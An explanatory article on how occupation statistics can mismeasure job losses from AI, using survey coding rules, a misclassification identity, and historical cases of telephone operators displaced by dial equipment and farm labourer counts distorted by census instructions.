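# How official occupation statistics can mismeasure jobs lost to AI

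## How a job becomes a number in an occupation table

Official occupation statistics are government counts of how many people do each kind of work. Economists use them to judge whether a technology is taking jobs away. For artificial intelligence, they usually pick out the occupations most exposed to it and check whether the number of workers in them has fallen. They often choose these occupations by an exposure score, which rates how far AI can do an occupation's tasks or how much people already use it for them. This method works only if a fall in the count reflects a real loss of jobs, which it often does. But the count can also fall because the coders who classify jobs start reading a job title differently, and it can hold steady while machines take over much of the occupation's work.

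An occupation here is a category in an official list, grouping jobs with similar work. A job title is whatever an employer or worker calls the job. Occupational decline is a fall, for any reason, in the number of workers counted in an occupation. Displacement is a narrower term for the loss of work, or of openings that would otherwise have existed, because a technology now does the tasks.

An occupation's count can decline without any worker being displaced. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) recounts that before 2018 the official American list of occupations had no entry for data scientists, so statisticians counted them under "Mathematical Occupations - All Other". The 2018 revision gave them their own occupation, which took them out of the leftover category without any of them losing a job. Workers can also be displaced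 while their occupation's count rises. In the 1920s American telephone companies began replacing switchboard operators with dial equipment, city by city. Operators in those cities lost work, and young women who would have followed them lost the openings, but the national count of operators kept rising because the telephone system was growing.

### From the desk to the code

Suppose a woman works for an insurance company. She keys claims into a database, phones claimants about missing papers and approves the smallest claims herself. Her contract calls her a "client support associate". To enter a table she needs a code, and in the United States the code comes from the Standard Occupational Classification, or SOC. The list covers every job in the economy, military ones included, and the Office of Management and Budget (2009) requires all federal agencies that publish occupational data to use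 it. (The United Kingdom has a separate list of the same name. Each country revises its list about every ten years.)

The SOC has no occupation called "client support associate". The associate's work combines parts of three occupations it does have, which are insurance claims clerk, claims adjuster and customer service representative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles* tell coders to classify jobs by the work performed. If a job fits two occupations, coders should choose the one that requires the highest skill, or, if the skills do not differ, the one that takes up most of the worker's time. Under that rule, the few approvals she makes might put her among the adjusters, even though she spends most of the week typing. Supervisors of clerical and manual workers are coded as first-line supervisors if they spend at least 80% of their time supervising. Those who spend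 less are coded with the workers they supervise, so a team leader who supervises clerks for 75% of her time counts as a clerk. Work that no detailed occupation describes goes into an "All Other" category.

Whether anyone applies these rules to her properly depends on what the coder gets to see, and that depends on the survey.

In the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the American unemployment rate, an interviewer asks what kind of work each worker does and what their usual activities or duties are. One responsible person answers for the household, so a husband may describe his wife's job. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey Interviewing Manual* (2015) warns that an occupation is "not necessarily his/her job title" and that one-word answers such as "clerk" or "manager" are usually far too general to code, so interviewers are supposed to ask for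 more detail. Coders in Jeffersonville, Indiana, then turn the description into a four-digit code from a Census list derived from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). In most later months, the interviewer only checks whether the earlier description still holds (dependent coding).

The last step is weighting. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, each person in the sample represents about 2,500 people on average. If a husband says his wife, a claims clerk, is "in customer service" and the coder classifies her that way, the month's estimate has about 2,500 too few claims clerks and 2,500 too many customer service representatives. In any one month, the estimate for an occupation with 100,000 workers is based on about forty people in the sample.

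The much larger American Community Survey also begins with written answers about work. According to Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely (2014), in *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding*, the Census Bureau assigns more than 2 million industry and occupation codes a year. To cut the cost, it developed a statistical model that assigns codes from the wording of the answers, which clerks had previously done. How an answer such as "client support" is coded then depends on a model fitted to past answers.

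### Who answers, and who is missing

In an employer survey such as the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), establishments report their staff by occupation. The person who fills in the form has payroll records and perhaps a job description, but may never have watched the worker do the job. Employers are supposed to classify workers by the work they do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods* gives the example of a trained engineer working as a drafter, who counts as a drafter.

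The CPS counts each person once, at the job where they work the most hours, while OEWS counts jobs, so somebody with two employers can appear twice. OEWS also leaves out the self-employed, private households and most of agriculture, all of which the CPS includes. If the insurer dismisses the woman and buys the same work from her as a freelancer, her job drops out of OEWS, but the CPS still counts her as employed, quite possibly under the same occupation code.

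OEWS is far bigger than the household survey. It samples about 1.1 million establishments over three years and pools their responses, but the full population is about 8.8 million. Of the roughly 1,063,000 sampled establishments still in business and in scope, about 704,000 replied, a response rate of 66.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates* describe how statisticians fill in the missing data. For each establishment without usable data, they take total employment from unemployment-insurance records and predict the mix of occupations, typically from the ten most similar establishments that did respond, matching on industry, area, ownership and size. Total employment is therefore based on reliable records, but its division into occupations is partly a prediction. If firms that had reorganised around AI were also less likely to respond, the model would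 assign them the occupation mix of similar firms that had not reorganised.

Those unemployment-insurance records are the main American example of an administrative source, meaning one that exists because the law requires employers to file it. They cover nearly all employers and do not depend on survey responses. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, describes how the Census Bureau links the wage records so that researchers can follow a worker from one employer through unemployment to the next, with a lag of four to six months. The linked records give each worker's industry but not their occupation, so they show that an insurance company pays the claims clerk, but not whether the clerk processes claims, does actuarial work or cleans the offices. They also leave out independent contractors.

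Some states have begun to collect job titles with their wage records, but titles are of limited help in identifying occupations. Ikudo, Lane and colleagues, in *Occupational Classifications*, tried to assign occupations to the job titles in the personnel records of eight large public universities. They found that one "program coordinator" ran the business side of a research centre while another worked with students, so the same title covered two occupations. Other titles, such as "professional aide", were too vague to classify confidently. They concluded that titles are not consistent enough across institutions to determine occupations on their own.

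Counts of this kind also don't record why a job was lost. Beech adds that no single source can reliably identify firms that shrink by attrition (not replacing people who leave). This is a serious gap in measuring displacement, because a job cut this way leaves no dismissed worker for a survey to find.

### Four distortions

Reclassification moves an unchanged job from one occupation to another because the official list or the job's title has changed. If the insurer renames its claims clerks "claims analysts" and coders follow the new title, the table loses clerks and gains analysts even though nobody has changed jobs. The SOC's rules should prevent this because the work is the same, but coders see only the words used to describe the work, and a new title changes those words.

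Task drift is a change in the work done under a job title that stays the same. For example, when software starts to read claim forms, a claims clerk might spend the freed hours on the telephone, and her occupation code may not change. Drift can also lead to reclassification. If approving claims becomes a real part of a clerk's job, the highest-skill rule, which codes a mixed job by its most skilled work, reclassifies the clerk as an adjuster. The count of clerks then falls even though nobody was dismissed.

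Crosswalk error arises when the official list of occupations changes. *A New Approach to Industry and Occupation Recoding in the CPS* describes how codes appear, disappear or change scope, so that new data are no longer directly comparable with old. Researchers link the two with a crosswalk, a table that converts codes from one list into the other, often by splitting a category in fixed proportions. Suppose an old category held 200,000 workers and the crosswalk assigns 60% of them to a new occupation, for an estimated 120,000 workers before the change. If only 50% of the 200,000 really did that work, the first count under the new list will be 100,000. The joined series then shows a 17% fall, even though the number of people doing that work did not change.

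The remaining distortion is error in self-reported occupation, which is coded from how workers, or others in their household, describe the work. A vague answer or a coder's wrong guess can put the worker in the wrong category. Such errors are common. Ikudo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which CPS answers matched the employer's report for only 59.7% of workers in detailed occupations and 83.3% in broad groups. The employer may have been wrong in some of the mismatches, but with this much disagreement, detailed codes can't be treated as nearly exact.

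### The arithmetic of a measured decline

A short identity shows what misrecording does to a trend. Let n be the list of true counts, one number for each occupation. Let P be a table of probabilities in which the entry in row i and column j gives the chance that a worker truly in occupation i appears in the statistics under occupation j. Each row adds up to 1. Leaving sampling error aside, the recorded counts m are

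m = P′n

where P′ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. In words, the recorded size of an occupation is the number of its own workers whom the statistics place correctly, plus everyone who strays in from elsewhere. Nothing here is special to jobs. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) uses the same identity for people whom a proxy assigns to racial groups.

Between two dates both n and P can change, and the change in the recorded counts splits exactly into two parts:

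change in m = P′(now) × change in n + change in P′ × old n

The first part is the real movement of workers, as recorded with today's errors. The second is decline or growth produced by measurement, and it can be large even when no worker has moved. Reclassification and changes in self-reporting error both enter through P, as does crosswalk error if one defines the true occupations by a single list throughout.

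In a simplified example, occupation A has 100,000 workers, occupation B has 400,000, and nobody changes occupation. At first, the statistics count 10% of A's workers under B. Later, they count 30% of A's workers under B, perhaps because employers have begun to prefer B's title for the same work. They never count B's workers under A.

| | True workers, both dates | Recorded at first | Recorded later | Recorded change |
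|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 | −22% |
| B | 400,000 | 410,000 | 430,000 | +5% |
| A and B together | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0% |

Anyone looking only at occupation A would see it collapsing. The same 20,000 people produce a proportionally modest gain in occupation B because B is larger, so the gain seldom attracts notice. Adding the two counts together reveals the error, but only someone who knows which two occupations are involved can do this.

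A recorded decline can also be partly real and partly artificial. Suppose 10,000 of A's workers lose their jobs over the same period and leave employment. Recorded A then falls from 90,000 to 63,000, or 30%, when the true fall is 10%. Of the 27,000 workers missing from the table, the identity assigns 7,000 to real losses and 20,000 to measurement. Pairing the old P with the change in n, and the new n with the change in P, would instead give 9,000 and 18,000, because the 2,000 overlap between the two effects would count as real losses. The errors can also hide a real decline. If A shrinks from 100,000 to 80,000 while the share misrecorded as B drops from 30% to 12.5%, the table shows 70,000 at both dates.

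A constant error rate does much less harm. If the misrecorded share stays at 10%, a true 20% fall in A lowers the recorded count from 90,000 to 72,000, which is also a 20% fall. Economists often rely on the error rate being constant. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (2023) estimates a table like P for occupation codes, which it calls a garbling matrix, and assumes that the errors depend only on a worker's true occupation and not on the date. That may be reasonable while job titles and coding practice stay the same, but it is a poor assumption when employers are renaming jobs around a new technology.

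A bigger sample will not fix the problem. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019), which uses the example of sorting companies into web shops and others, shows that the bias can persist in large samples even when the classifier is highly accurate. With two categories, the bias disappears only if there are no errors or if the errors in each direction cancel. In the example above, they would cancel at the first date if the statistics also recorded 2.5% of B's workers as A, so that 10,000 people were misclassified each way. The count for A would then be correct, but it would fall by 20% if the share of A's workers who were misclassified rose to 30%. Statisticians can correct for such bias if they know the error rates, usually from a sample checked by hand. But *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) warns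 that concept drift, a change over time in the relation between the data and the categories, may make the bias of automated coding worse, so a correction based on the previous year's errors may not fit new job titles.

The identity does not capture task drift, because n counts only the workers in a category, whatever their work involves. If P is perfect, so that every claims clerk has the right code, and n stays at 100,000, both terms are zero. Yet the clerks may have typed all day at the first date and hardly at all at the second. Some may now do work that once belonged to another occupation, whose openings have disappeared as a result. The table would still correctly show 100,000 claims clerks at both dates.

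## Telephone operators: a displacement the national count concealed

American telephone operators lost much of their original work while their official count kept rising. In the early twentieth century, a caller gave the number to an operator, usually a young woman, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1919 AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies that dominated American telephone service, began installing equipment that let subscribers dial local calls themselves.

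The counts below come from the historical tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*. The dial shares come from *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), which takes them from AT&T's records.

| Census | Telephone operators | Progress of the dial |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 19,000 | Bell service manual |
| 1910 | 98,000 | Bell service manual |
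| 1920 | 190,000 | First Bell conversions, from 1919 |
| 1930 | 249,000 | 32% of Bell telephones |
| 1940 | 214,000 | 60% of Bell telephones |
| 1950 | 367,000 | After a wartime halt in installation |
| 1960 | 372,000 | Conversion continuing |
| 1970 | 420,000 | Eight years before conversion ended |

(The tables also give 375,000 for 1950, under a different code list.) *Women's Occupations Through Seven Decades* (Hooks 1947) provides an independent check for the early years. It gives the number of women operators and their share of all operators. Dividing the number by the share yields the same totals to the nearest thousand from 1900 to 1930, and about 208,000 for 1940.

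During the 1920s, the Bell companies moved almost a third of their telephones to dial, but the number of operators grew by 59,000. The only fall, of 14% in the 1930s, coincided with the Great Depression, when telephone companies lost customers. By 1970 there were more than twice as many operators as in 1920. Anyone using this series to test whether the dial displaced operators would probably have concluded that it did not.

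### What kept the count up

The main reason was that Americans made more calls. Manual switching also became harder as the network grew, because a new subscriber in an exchange of 1,000 added 1,000 possible connections. Operators had to learn more switchboard positions, and more calls passed through several operators. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that AT&T automated mainly to escape this problem. In their data, a city's population explained more of where and when the dial was adopted than any other characteristic. The dial therefore tended to arrive where demand for operators was already growing, which made its effect especially hard to see in a national total.

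Hooks describes an earlier case, in which a new type of switchboard cut the time needed for each call around 1900, yet the number of women operators rose from 15,327 to 88,262 over the next decade. She also found that growth slowed from 102% in the 1910s to 32% in the 1920s. The slowdown looks in hindsight like an effect of dial telephones, though growth also slows as an industry matures, even without automation.

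By a rough calculation, the growth in operator jobs during the 1920s could have hidden about 35,000 jobs that were never created because of the dial telephone. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. If a dial telephone needed half as many operators as a manual one, and Bell's dial share of 32% applied to the whole industry, the same telephones would have needed about 217,000 operators in 1930 without the dial (182,000 ÷ (1 − 0.32 × 0.5)). The national count shows the increase of 47,000 but not the further 35,000 jobs that would have existed. The real figure could be quite different, partly because the rising cost of manual service might have slowed the network's growth without the dial.

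Part of the growth happened outside the telephone companies. Hotels, hospitals and large firms hired operators for their own private switchboards, and the census counted them in the same occupation as telephone company operators. There were about 2,400 of these private switchboard operators in 1910, mostly men, and 41,000 in 1940.

Operators' work changed too. Dial equipment handled local calls, but companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information, emergencies and subscribers who did not yet have a dial. These tasks were more complex, and the companies wanted experienced women for them. The job title stayed the same while the routine part of the job disappeared, which is an example of task drift.

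Feigenbaum and Gross went back to the individual census records and divided the operators by industry and age. Their percentages give the following numbers, in thousands:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone industry: white, American-born women aged 16–25 | 52 | 92 | 108 | 42 |
| Telephone industry: everyone else | 21 | 42 | 74 | 110 |
| Private switchboards in other industries | 2 | 6 | 23 | 41 |
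| All operators | 75 | 140 | 205 | 194 |

Between 1930 and 1940, the national count of telephone operators fell by only 5%. Over the same decade, the number of young women operators in the telephone industry fell by 61%, while the number of other operators in the industry grew by 48% and the number of private switchboard operators grew by 80%. The entry-level job had largely collapsed, but growth in the other two groups nearly offset the loss.

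The dial accounted for only part of the 61%. More teenagers were finishing high school, and the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 20 who worked fell from 38.9% to 28.3% during the decade. But among those who did work, the share employed as telephone-company operators also dropped, from 4.0% to 1.3%.

These totals are lower than the published ones, by as much as 50,000 in 1920. Feigenbaum and Gross left out farm residents and anyone under 16, which may explain some of the gap. The trend also depends on the tabulation, since the published series fell by 14% in the 1930s and theirs fell by 5%.

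### Comparing cities

Dividing the count by age and industry shows where operator jobs disappeared, but not how much of the decline was due to dial service and how much to the Depression. To separate the two, Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that had switched to dial with cities that had not.

The researchers first had to date each city's cutover, when engineers took a few minutes to disconnect the manual switchboards and connect the dial equipment. AT&T had no complete list, because its regional companies made their own decisions, but its archives held a 1937 document covering 164 American cities of more than 50,000 people. For other places, the researchers reviewed more than 26,000 pages of digitised newspapers, which reported cutovers because readers needed to know when to start dialling. Where a city appeared in both sources, the dates nearly always agreed. They found 688 cities that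 had switched before the census of April 1940.

The outcome data came from complete census records for 1910 to 1940, which list every person's age, sex, city, occupation and industry. The main analysis covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because places of that size usually converted all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover by 1940. Similar towns sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a comparable mill town ten miles away, did so in March 1939.

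The authors then estimated an event study, a regression that lines cities up by the time since their own cutover rather than by calendar year. In simplified form, for city i, age j and census year t:

log(operators) = Σ βₛ Dₛ + city-and-age effect + age-and-year effect + population controls + error

Dₛ equals 1 if the city's first cutover came s years before the census, with negative values of s for censuses before the cutover. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities. The year effect removes anything that affected all cities equally, including the national part of the Depression. The regression controls for population because larger cities switched earlier and may have followed different trends anyway. Each βₛ measures how much the number of operators had changed since just before the cutover, compared with cities that had not switched.

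Before a city switched to dial service, the number of young women working as operators was growing moderately. After the switch, it immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The loss was permanent and amounted to nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in those cities. It affected more women than this figure suggests, because turnover among operators ran as high as 40% a year, so a switchboard with 100 positions might employ 400 different women over a decade. By one estimate, nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940. A telephone company could remove many positions by not replacing women who left, so that no one lost a job but later school-leavers had fewer openings.

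The result looks robust. More than 90% of the cities never switched during the period, so the comparison group was large, and three alternative estimators produced consistent results. A separate analysis of larger cities, based on the share of subscribers with dial service, produced similar results.

A few thousand workers missing from the census barely change a national count, but they can look like mass displacement in data that track individual cities. Feigenbaum and Gross dropped 56 cities that reported occupations anomalously. In some of them, at least one census recorded an occupation for almost no working-age adults. Several of these cities were neighbours, such as Bangor and Brewer in Maine in 1920, which suggests that enumerators made mistakes. In the raw data, Bangor's operators would seem to disappear in 1920 and return in 1930.

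### The women who lost the work

City totals do not show what happened to individual operators, who were hard to follow between censuses because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced 16,253 operators from the 1920 census to 1930, and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, using FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age, race, birthplace and family status, and weighted the sample because genealogists trace some kinds of people more than others.

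Operators whose city switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators ten years later. Most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, and this drop removed about a third of the extra chance that an operator would still be in the job. For women over 25, who were the most likely to stay, the drop was 12 to 14 points. These women were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all.

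Among former operators who were still working, women from dial cities were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of women from manual cities. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Few operators moved to a private switchboard because of the cutover. ETHW's encyclopedia article *Telephone Operators* mentions that many operators found work at office switchboards. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that a cutover raised the chance of such a move by less than half a percentage point, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. So the growth of private switchboards kept the national count up but did little for the women the dial had displaced.

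Young women who reached working age after a cutover fared better. Their employment rate barely changed (by 0.03 percentage points), while the share working as telephone-company operators fell by 0.66 points. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants, where pay was lower. The data show no sign that they pushed other groups out of these jobs.

The evidence for unchanged employment is less precise than the evidence for lost operator jobs. The standard error on the employment estimate is 0.43 points, so the data barely rule out the possibility that every lost operator job left one more young woman out of work. The wage data cannot rule out changes of up to 10% in either direction. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after cutovers. The next generation usually seems to have found other work locally, provided that demand was reasonably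 strong.

All of this is consistent with the finding of displacement. A young woman in Lawrence who became a typist in 1930 because the exchange had stopped hiring lost an opening to a machine, even though she had a job. Occupation data can show that lost opening, while the employment rate measures whether she found other work.

### Why AI is harder to measure

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that they could measure all this because telephone operation was a "well-defined, well-measured occupation" and its automation was a discrete event. Their description of the occupation is mostly right. In 1920 an operator's main task was connecting calls, so a machine that connected calls reduced the number of people with that title. The title matched the work less closely after a cutover, when the remaining operators did different work.

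Two tabulations of the 1920 census differ by 50,000 operators, so "well-measured" needs more qualification. But the city comparison can tolerate a good deal of error. If the census missed the same share of operators everywhere, the year effects would absorb the error, and the city effects would absorb any lasting local error. Recording errors would bias the result only if recording changed in dial cities when they switched to dial, for instance if the remaining operators began calling themselves clerks. There is no obvious reason for them to have done so.

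AI lacks most of these advantages. It can do some of the tasks in many occupations, but few job titles correspond to a single task that it takes over completely. The dial plainly replaced labour, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross note that AI is a broad category with different effects on different kinds of work, and that researchers often can't tell whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive.

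AI also has no cutover date. A town's newspaper announced the day the telephones would switch, but an insurer's claims clerks might hand more of their reading to software gradually. And because firms in every city can buy the same AI service in the same week, there is no obvious equivalent of Lowell, which was still manual fourteen years after Lawrence had switched.

The CPS also has only about one respondent for every 2,500 people, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross had a record of everyone in the country. A survey that sparse in 1930 would have included roughly 43 of the telephone industry's 108,000 young women operators, spread nationwide, which is too few to detect a cutover in Lawrence.

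Feigenbaum and Gross add that few of today's technologies would affect a single group as large as the operators, and that most jobs at risk will disappear less abruptly. The first point seems doubtful, since they themselves compare the share of women's jobs exposed to the dial with the share of today's workforce in customer service, where automation is already under way. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), employers reported 2.6 million customer service representatives in May 2025, or 1.7% of all jobs. If the second point is right, workers would have time to adjust, but the losses would be harder to measure because a slow loss is easy to mistake for an ordinary trend.

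Growing demand can mask displacement even without the special conditions of the telephone industry. If an insurer's claims double and AI halves the number of clerks needed per claim, the number of clerks stays the same. A steady or rising count in an occupation exposed to AI is therefore weak evidence against displacement unless one also knows how much demand for its work has grown.

### How many operators are left

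The count eventually collapsed, but the size of the fall depends on who counts as an operator. By 2002 the official list had split the old occupation into telephone operators, who help callers with directory information and special billing, and switchboard operators, who relay calls for an organisation. The switchboard category includes answering services.

Employers reported 46,420 telephone operators and another 226,890 switchboard operators in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The table compares these figures with later employer counts and with household estimates from the American Community Survey.

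| | Telephone operators | Switchboard operators | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, 2002 | 46,420 | 226,890 | 273,310 |
| Employers, 2011 | 14,890 | 132,680 | 147,570 |
| Employers, 2023 | 4,600 | 43,830 | 48,430 |
| Employers, 2025 | 3,430 | 34,280 | 37,710 |
| Households, 2014 | 42,952 | 34,706 | 77,658 |
| Households, 2023 and 2024 | 27,682 | 18,631 | 46,313 |

(The last row combines telephone operators in 2023 with switchboard operators in 2024.)

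The number of telephone operators fell 99%, from 420,000 in 1970 to 3,430 in 2025, if today's switchboard operators are left out. Including them makes the fall 91%. This is the fairer comparison, because the old census occupation included private switchboard operators in 1940 and almost certainly still did in 1970.

The difference was much larger fifteen years ago. The U.S. Census Bureau's short 2010 feature *First Telephone Operator* compares the 420,000 operators of 1970 with fewer than 30,000 "today", a fall of at least 93%. The later figure cannot include switchboard operators, because employers reported 132,680 of them in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Adding the telephone operators the bureau counted that month brings the total to 147,570, which makes the fall about 65%. Roughly a third of the 390,000 or so operators who seem to have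 vanished in the feature's comparison were counted as switchboard operators.

Some historical figures have a similar problem. According to ETHW, AT&T alone employed more than 350,000 operators at the peak in the late 1940s. The 1950 census counted 367,000 across all employers, which would leave fewer than 17,000 for independent telephone companies and private switchboards combined. Private switchboards alone employed 41,000 in 1940, so the AT&T figure probably includes operators who worked for other employers.

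Recent household and employer surveys give similar combined totals for telephone and switchboard operators but divide them between the two occupations in opposite ways. Data USA's *Telephone operators*, which republishes the household estimates, gives 27,682 telephone operators for 2023, with a margin of error of about 4,100. That is six times the 4,600 in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. For switchboard operators, the household estimate is lower than the employer count. Data USA's *Switchboard operators, including answering service* gives 18,631 for 2024, while the Bureau's employer count for 2023 is 43,830. The employer survey omits the self-employed, but that cannot explain why it counts more switchboard operators than the household survey does.

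According to Data USA, hospitals employ 28.8% of the telephone operators in the household data, or about 8,000 people, but employers reported only 1,080 in general hospitals. The most likely explanation is that someone who answers a hospital's main line writes "telephone operator" on the household form and is coded that way, while the hospital follows the official definitions and reports the same person as a switchboard operator.

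## Farm labourers: a decline partly made by census instructions

Unlike the national count of telephone operators, which hid a displacement, the count of American farm labourers once overstated a decline. It fell by about two million, or roughly a third, between the 1910 and 1920 censuses, a drop that could be mistaken for the effect of the tractor. More than half of the fall disappears under each of three corrections that statisticians later proposed. That part came mainly from the Census Bureau's instructions to enumerators on recording farmers' wives and children.

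### Wives and children on the home farm

Family members did much of the work on American farms without wages. Statisticians call someone who works without pay on a relative's farm or in a relative's business an unpaid family worker. The census can record an occupation for such a worker, but it doesn't count housework or chores, and distinguishing chores from farm work takes judgement. Between 1910 and 1920, the Census Bureau changed where it drew the line between them.

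*1910 Census*, from the historical census database IPUMS, reproduces the earlier instructions. The bureau warned enumerators that it "must never be taken for granted, without inquiry" that a woman or child had no occupation. Enumerators had to count a woman who regularly did outdoor farm work as a farm labourer, even if she worked for her husband without wages. The same rule applied to a child who worked for its parents on the farm, unless it did only chores or odd jobs.

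The later version, in IPUMS's *1920 Census*, omits the warning. Enumerators now had to write "none" for a woman who did farm, garden or dairy work only occasionally, or for "only a short time each day". She counted as a farm labourer only if she worked "regularly and most of the time". Children also had to work regularly to count.

Suppose a farmer's wife hoes vegetables and feeds the cattle for an hour every morning, then spends the rest of the day on housework. In 1910 a conscientious enumerator would probably have entered her as a farm labourer, because she did the work regularly. In 1920 the same enumerator should have written "none", even though her work had not changed. Adding neighbouring categories together would not have corrected the count, because she did not appear under another occupation, as a claims clerk with a new title would.

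The emphatic warning in 1910 probably mattered more than the definition. *The Changing Industrial Distribution of Gainful Workers* (Fabricant, 1949) compared the instructions for successive censuses and found that in 1900 a housewife with a gainful occupation counted even if she worked at it "only occasionally". That was looser than the 1910 rule, yet the count jumped in 1910. Historical Statistics of the United States' *Occupations* (2006) calls the 1910 census "particularly anomalous" and notes that far more women reported occupations that year, especially married women on farms. The bureau published the results but disavowed them, then rewrote the instructions for 1920.

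### Spring against midwinter

The bureau also moved the census date from 1 June in 1900 to 15 April in 1910 and 1 January in 1920, when most farms have little outdoor work.

In January, an enumerator might well have written "none" as the occupation of a farmer's daughter who helped with planting and harvest. This could happen even though enumerators asked for a person's usual occupation, and anyone idle on the day was supposed to report the work they did when employed.

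Carson (1949), in *Changes in the Industrial Composition of Manpower since the Civil War*, gives a rough idea of how much the census date mattered. In monthly surveys from 1941 and 1942, farm employment was about 1% below its annual average in April and 2.5% below it in January. Moving a census from April to January would therefore lower the count by about 1.5%. The bureau's adjusted figures put about 11.5 million people in farming in 1910, so the change of date would account for about 170,000 missing workers, less than a quarter of the number the bureau later added to agriculture for 1920. The true effect could have been larger, because the number of unpaid helpers varies more by season than the number of farmers, and winter work may have changed by the 1940s, but the instructions still look like the main cause.

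The census also moved from June in 1900 to April in 1910, which should have lowered the count of farm workers. The count rose sharply instead, so the change in instructions may have added more people than the difference between the two totals suggests.

### How Edwards adjusted the figures

Alba Edwards, the Census Bureau's specialist in occupational statistics, tried to make the censuses comparable in *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1940*. The bureau deducted just under 797,000 farm labourers, mainly women and children, from the 1910 count. It added about 819,000 workers to the 1920 count, of whom Fabricant puts 785,000 in agriculture. It had earlier corrected the 1890 count by adding 582,522 children.

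The table shows the adjusted series from the Census Bureau's historical tables, in thousands. The rows marked "before adjustment" are approximate figures that come from reversing the two corrections, assuming that both applied only to unpaid family workers.

| | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farm labourers, before adjustment | – | 6,167 | 4,163 | – | – |
| All farm labourers, adjusted | 5,125 | 5,370 | 4,948 | 4,290 | 3,632 |
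| Unpaid family workers, before adjustment | – | 3,311 | 1,848 | – | – |
| Unpaid family workers, adjusted | – | 2,514 | 2,633 | 1,660 | 1,208 |
| Hired farm labourers | – | 2,832 | 2,271 | 2,597 | 2,405 |
| Women farm labourers, adjusted | 697 | 895 | 892 | 645 | 351 |

(The totals for all farm labourers include foremen and a few self-employed workers.)

The number of farm labourers falls by 2.0 million (32%) between 1910 and 1920 before adjustment, and by 422,000 (8%) after it. The corrections remove nearly four-fifths of the apparent fall. Among unpaid family workers, a 44% fall becomes a 5% rise.

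The adjusted series for women barely changes in the 1910s, from 895,000 to 892,000, but this does not show that women's farm work held steady. According to Carson, much of Edwards's case for the 1920 correction rested on calculating how many people would have been at work if the 1910 percentages had still applied. This method tends to show little change whether or not any occurred.

The adjusted series is also oddly more volatile for women than for men. Between 1900 and 1910 the number of women rises by 28% and the number of men by only 1%. In the 1920s the number of women falls by 28% and the number of men by 10%. The bureau may have deducted too few women for 1910 and carried the excess into 1920, which seems more likely than women moving into farm labour and out again so much faster than men. If the bureau did make this error, part of the fall in the 1920s is an artefact as well.

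The number of hired workers fell by 20% in the 1910s and rose by 14% in the 1920s. The bureau made its 1920 correction mainly for women and children, so it would have left the count of hired men at its January level. The winter census date may explain some of the dip, and so may wartime demand for labour in the cities.

### The rival estimates

Carson thought that the bureau had deducted too few people for 1910 and should have added none for 1920. He estimated the 1910 overcount from school attendance, reasoning that as more children went to school, fewer would work. For boys aged 10 to 15 the calculation ran as follows:

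1. Between 1900 and 1920 the share attending school rose by 12.2 percentage points. By 1910 it had already risen by 8.7 points, or 71.3% of the total.
2. Over the same twenty years the share at work fell by 14.8 points. If 71.3% of that fall had also happened by 1910, the share would have dropped by 10.6 points.
3. The 1910 census showed a drop of only 1.3 points, which left an excess of 9.3 points.
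4. Applied to 5,464,228 boys, this gave an overcount of 508,173.

Adding similar estimates for girls and older teenagers brought the total to 1,286,668 people, all under 20. Carson made no deduction for adult women, although the 1910 instructions had especially affected married women on farms.

His method also treats the 1920 count of working children as correct, so it cannot show that the count needed no correction. He had other evidence for that. If enumerators had missed many working children in 1920, unusually many children should have been recorded as neither at work nor at school. Instead, the share at work or at school rose at each census, from 95% in 1900 to 96% in 1910 (after his correction), 97% in 1920 and 99% in 1930. The share of young men aged 16 to 20 at work also fell each time, from 76.8% in 1900 to 71.5% in 1910, 68.0% in 1920 and 55.7% in 1930. The 1920 figure therefore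 looks like part of a long decline in work among the young as schooling lengthened. This is fairly good evidence about children, but little evidence about farmers' wives.

The economist Clarence Long, whose work both Carson and Fabricant cite, tentatively put the 1910 overcount at about 1.4 million. He subtracted about 250,000 more agricultural workers from the 1910 figure than the bureau had, and he too did not adjust the 1920 figure.

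Applying each correction to the same starting figures gives three different declines:

| Correction | Farm labourers, 1910 | Farm labourers, 1920 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.17 million | 4.16 million | −32% |
| Census Bureau | 5.37 million | 4.95 million | −8% |
| Carson | 4.88 million | 4.16 million | −15% |
| Long | 5.12 million | 4.16 million | −19% |

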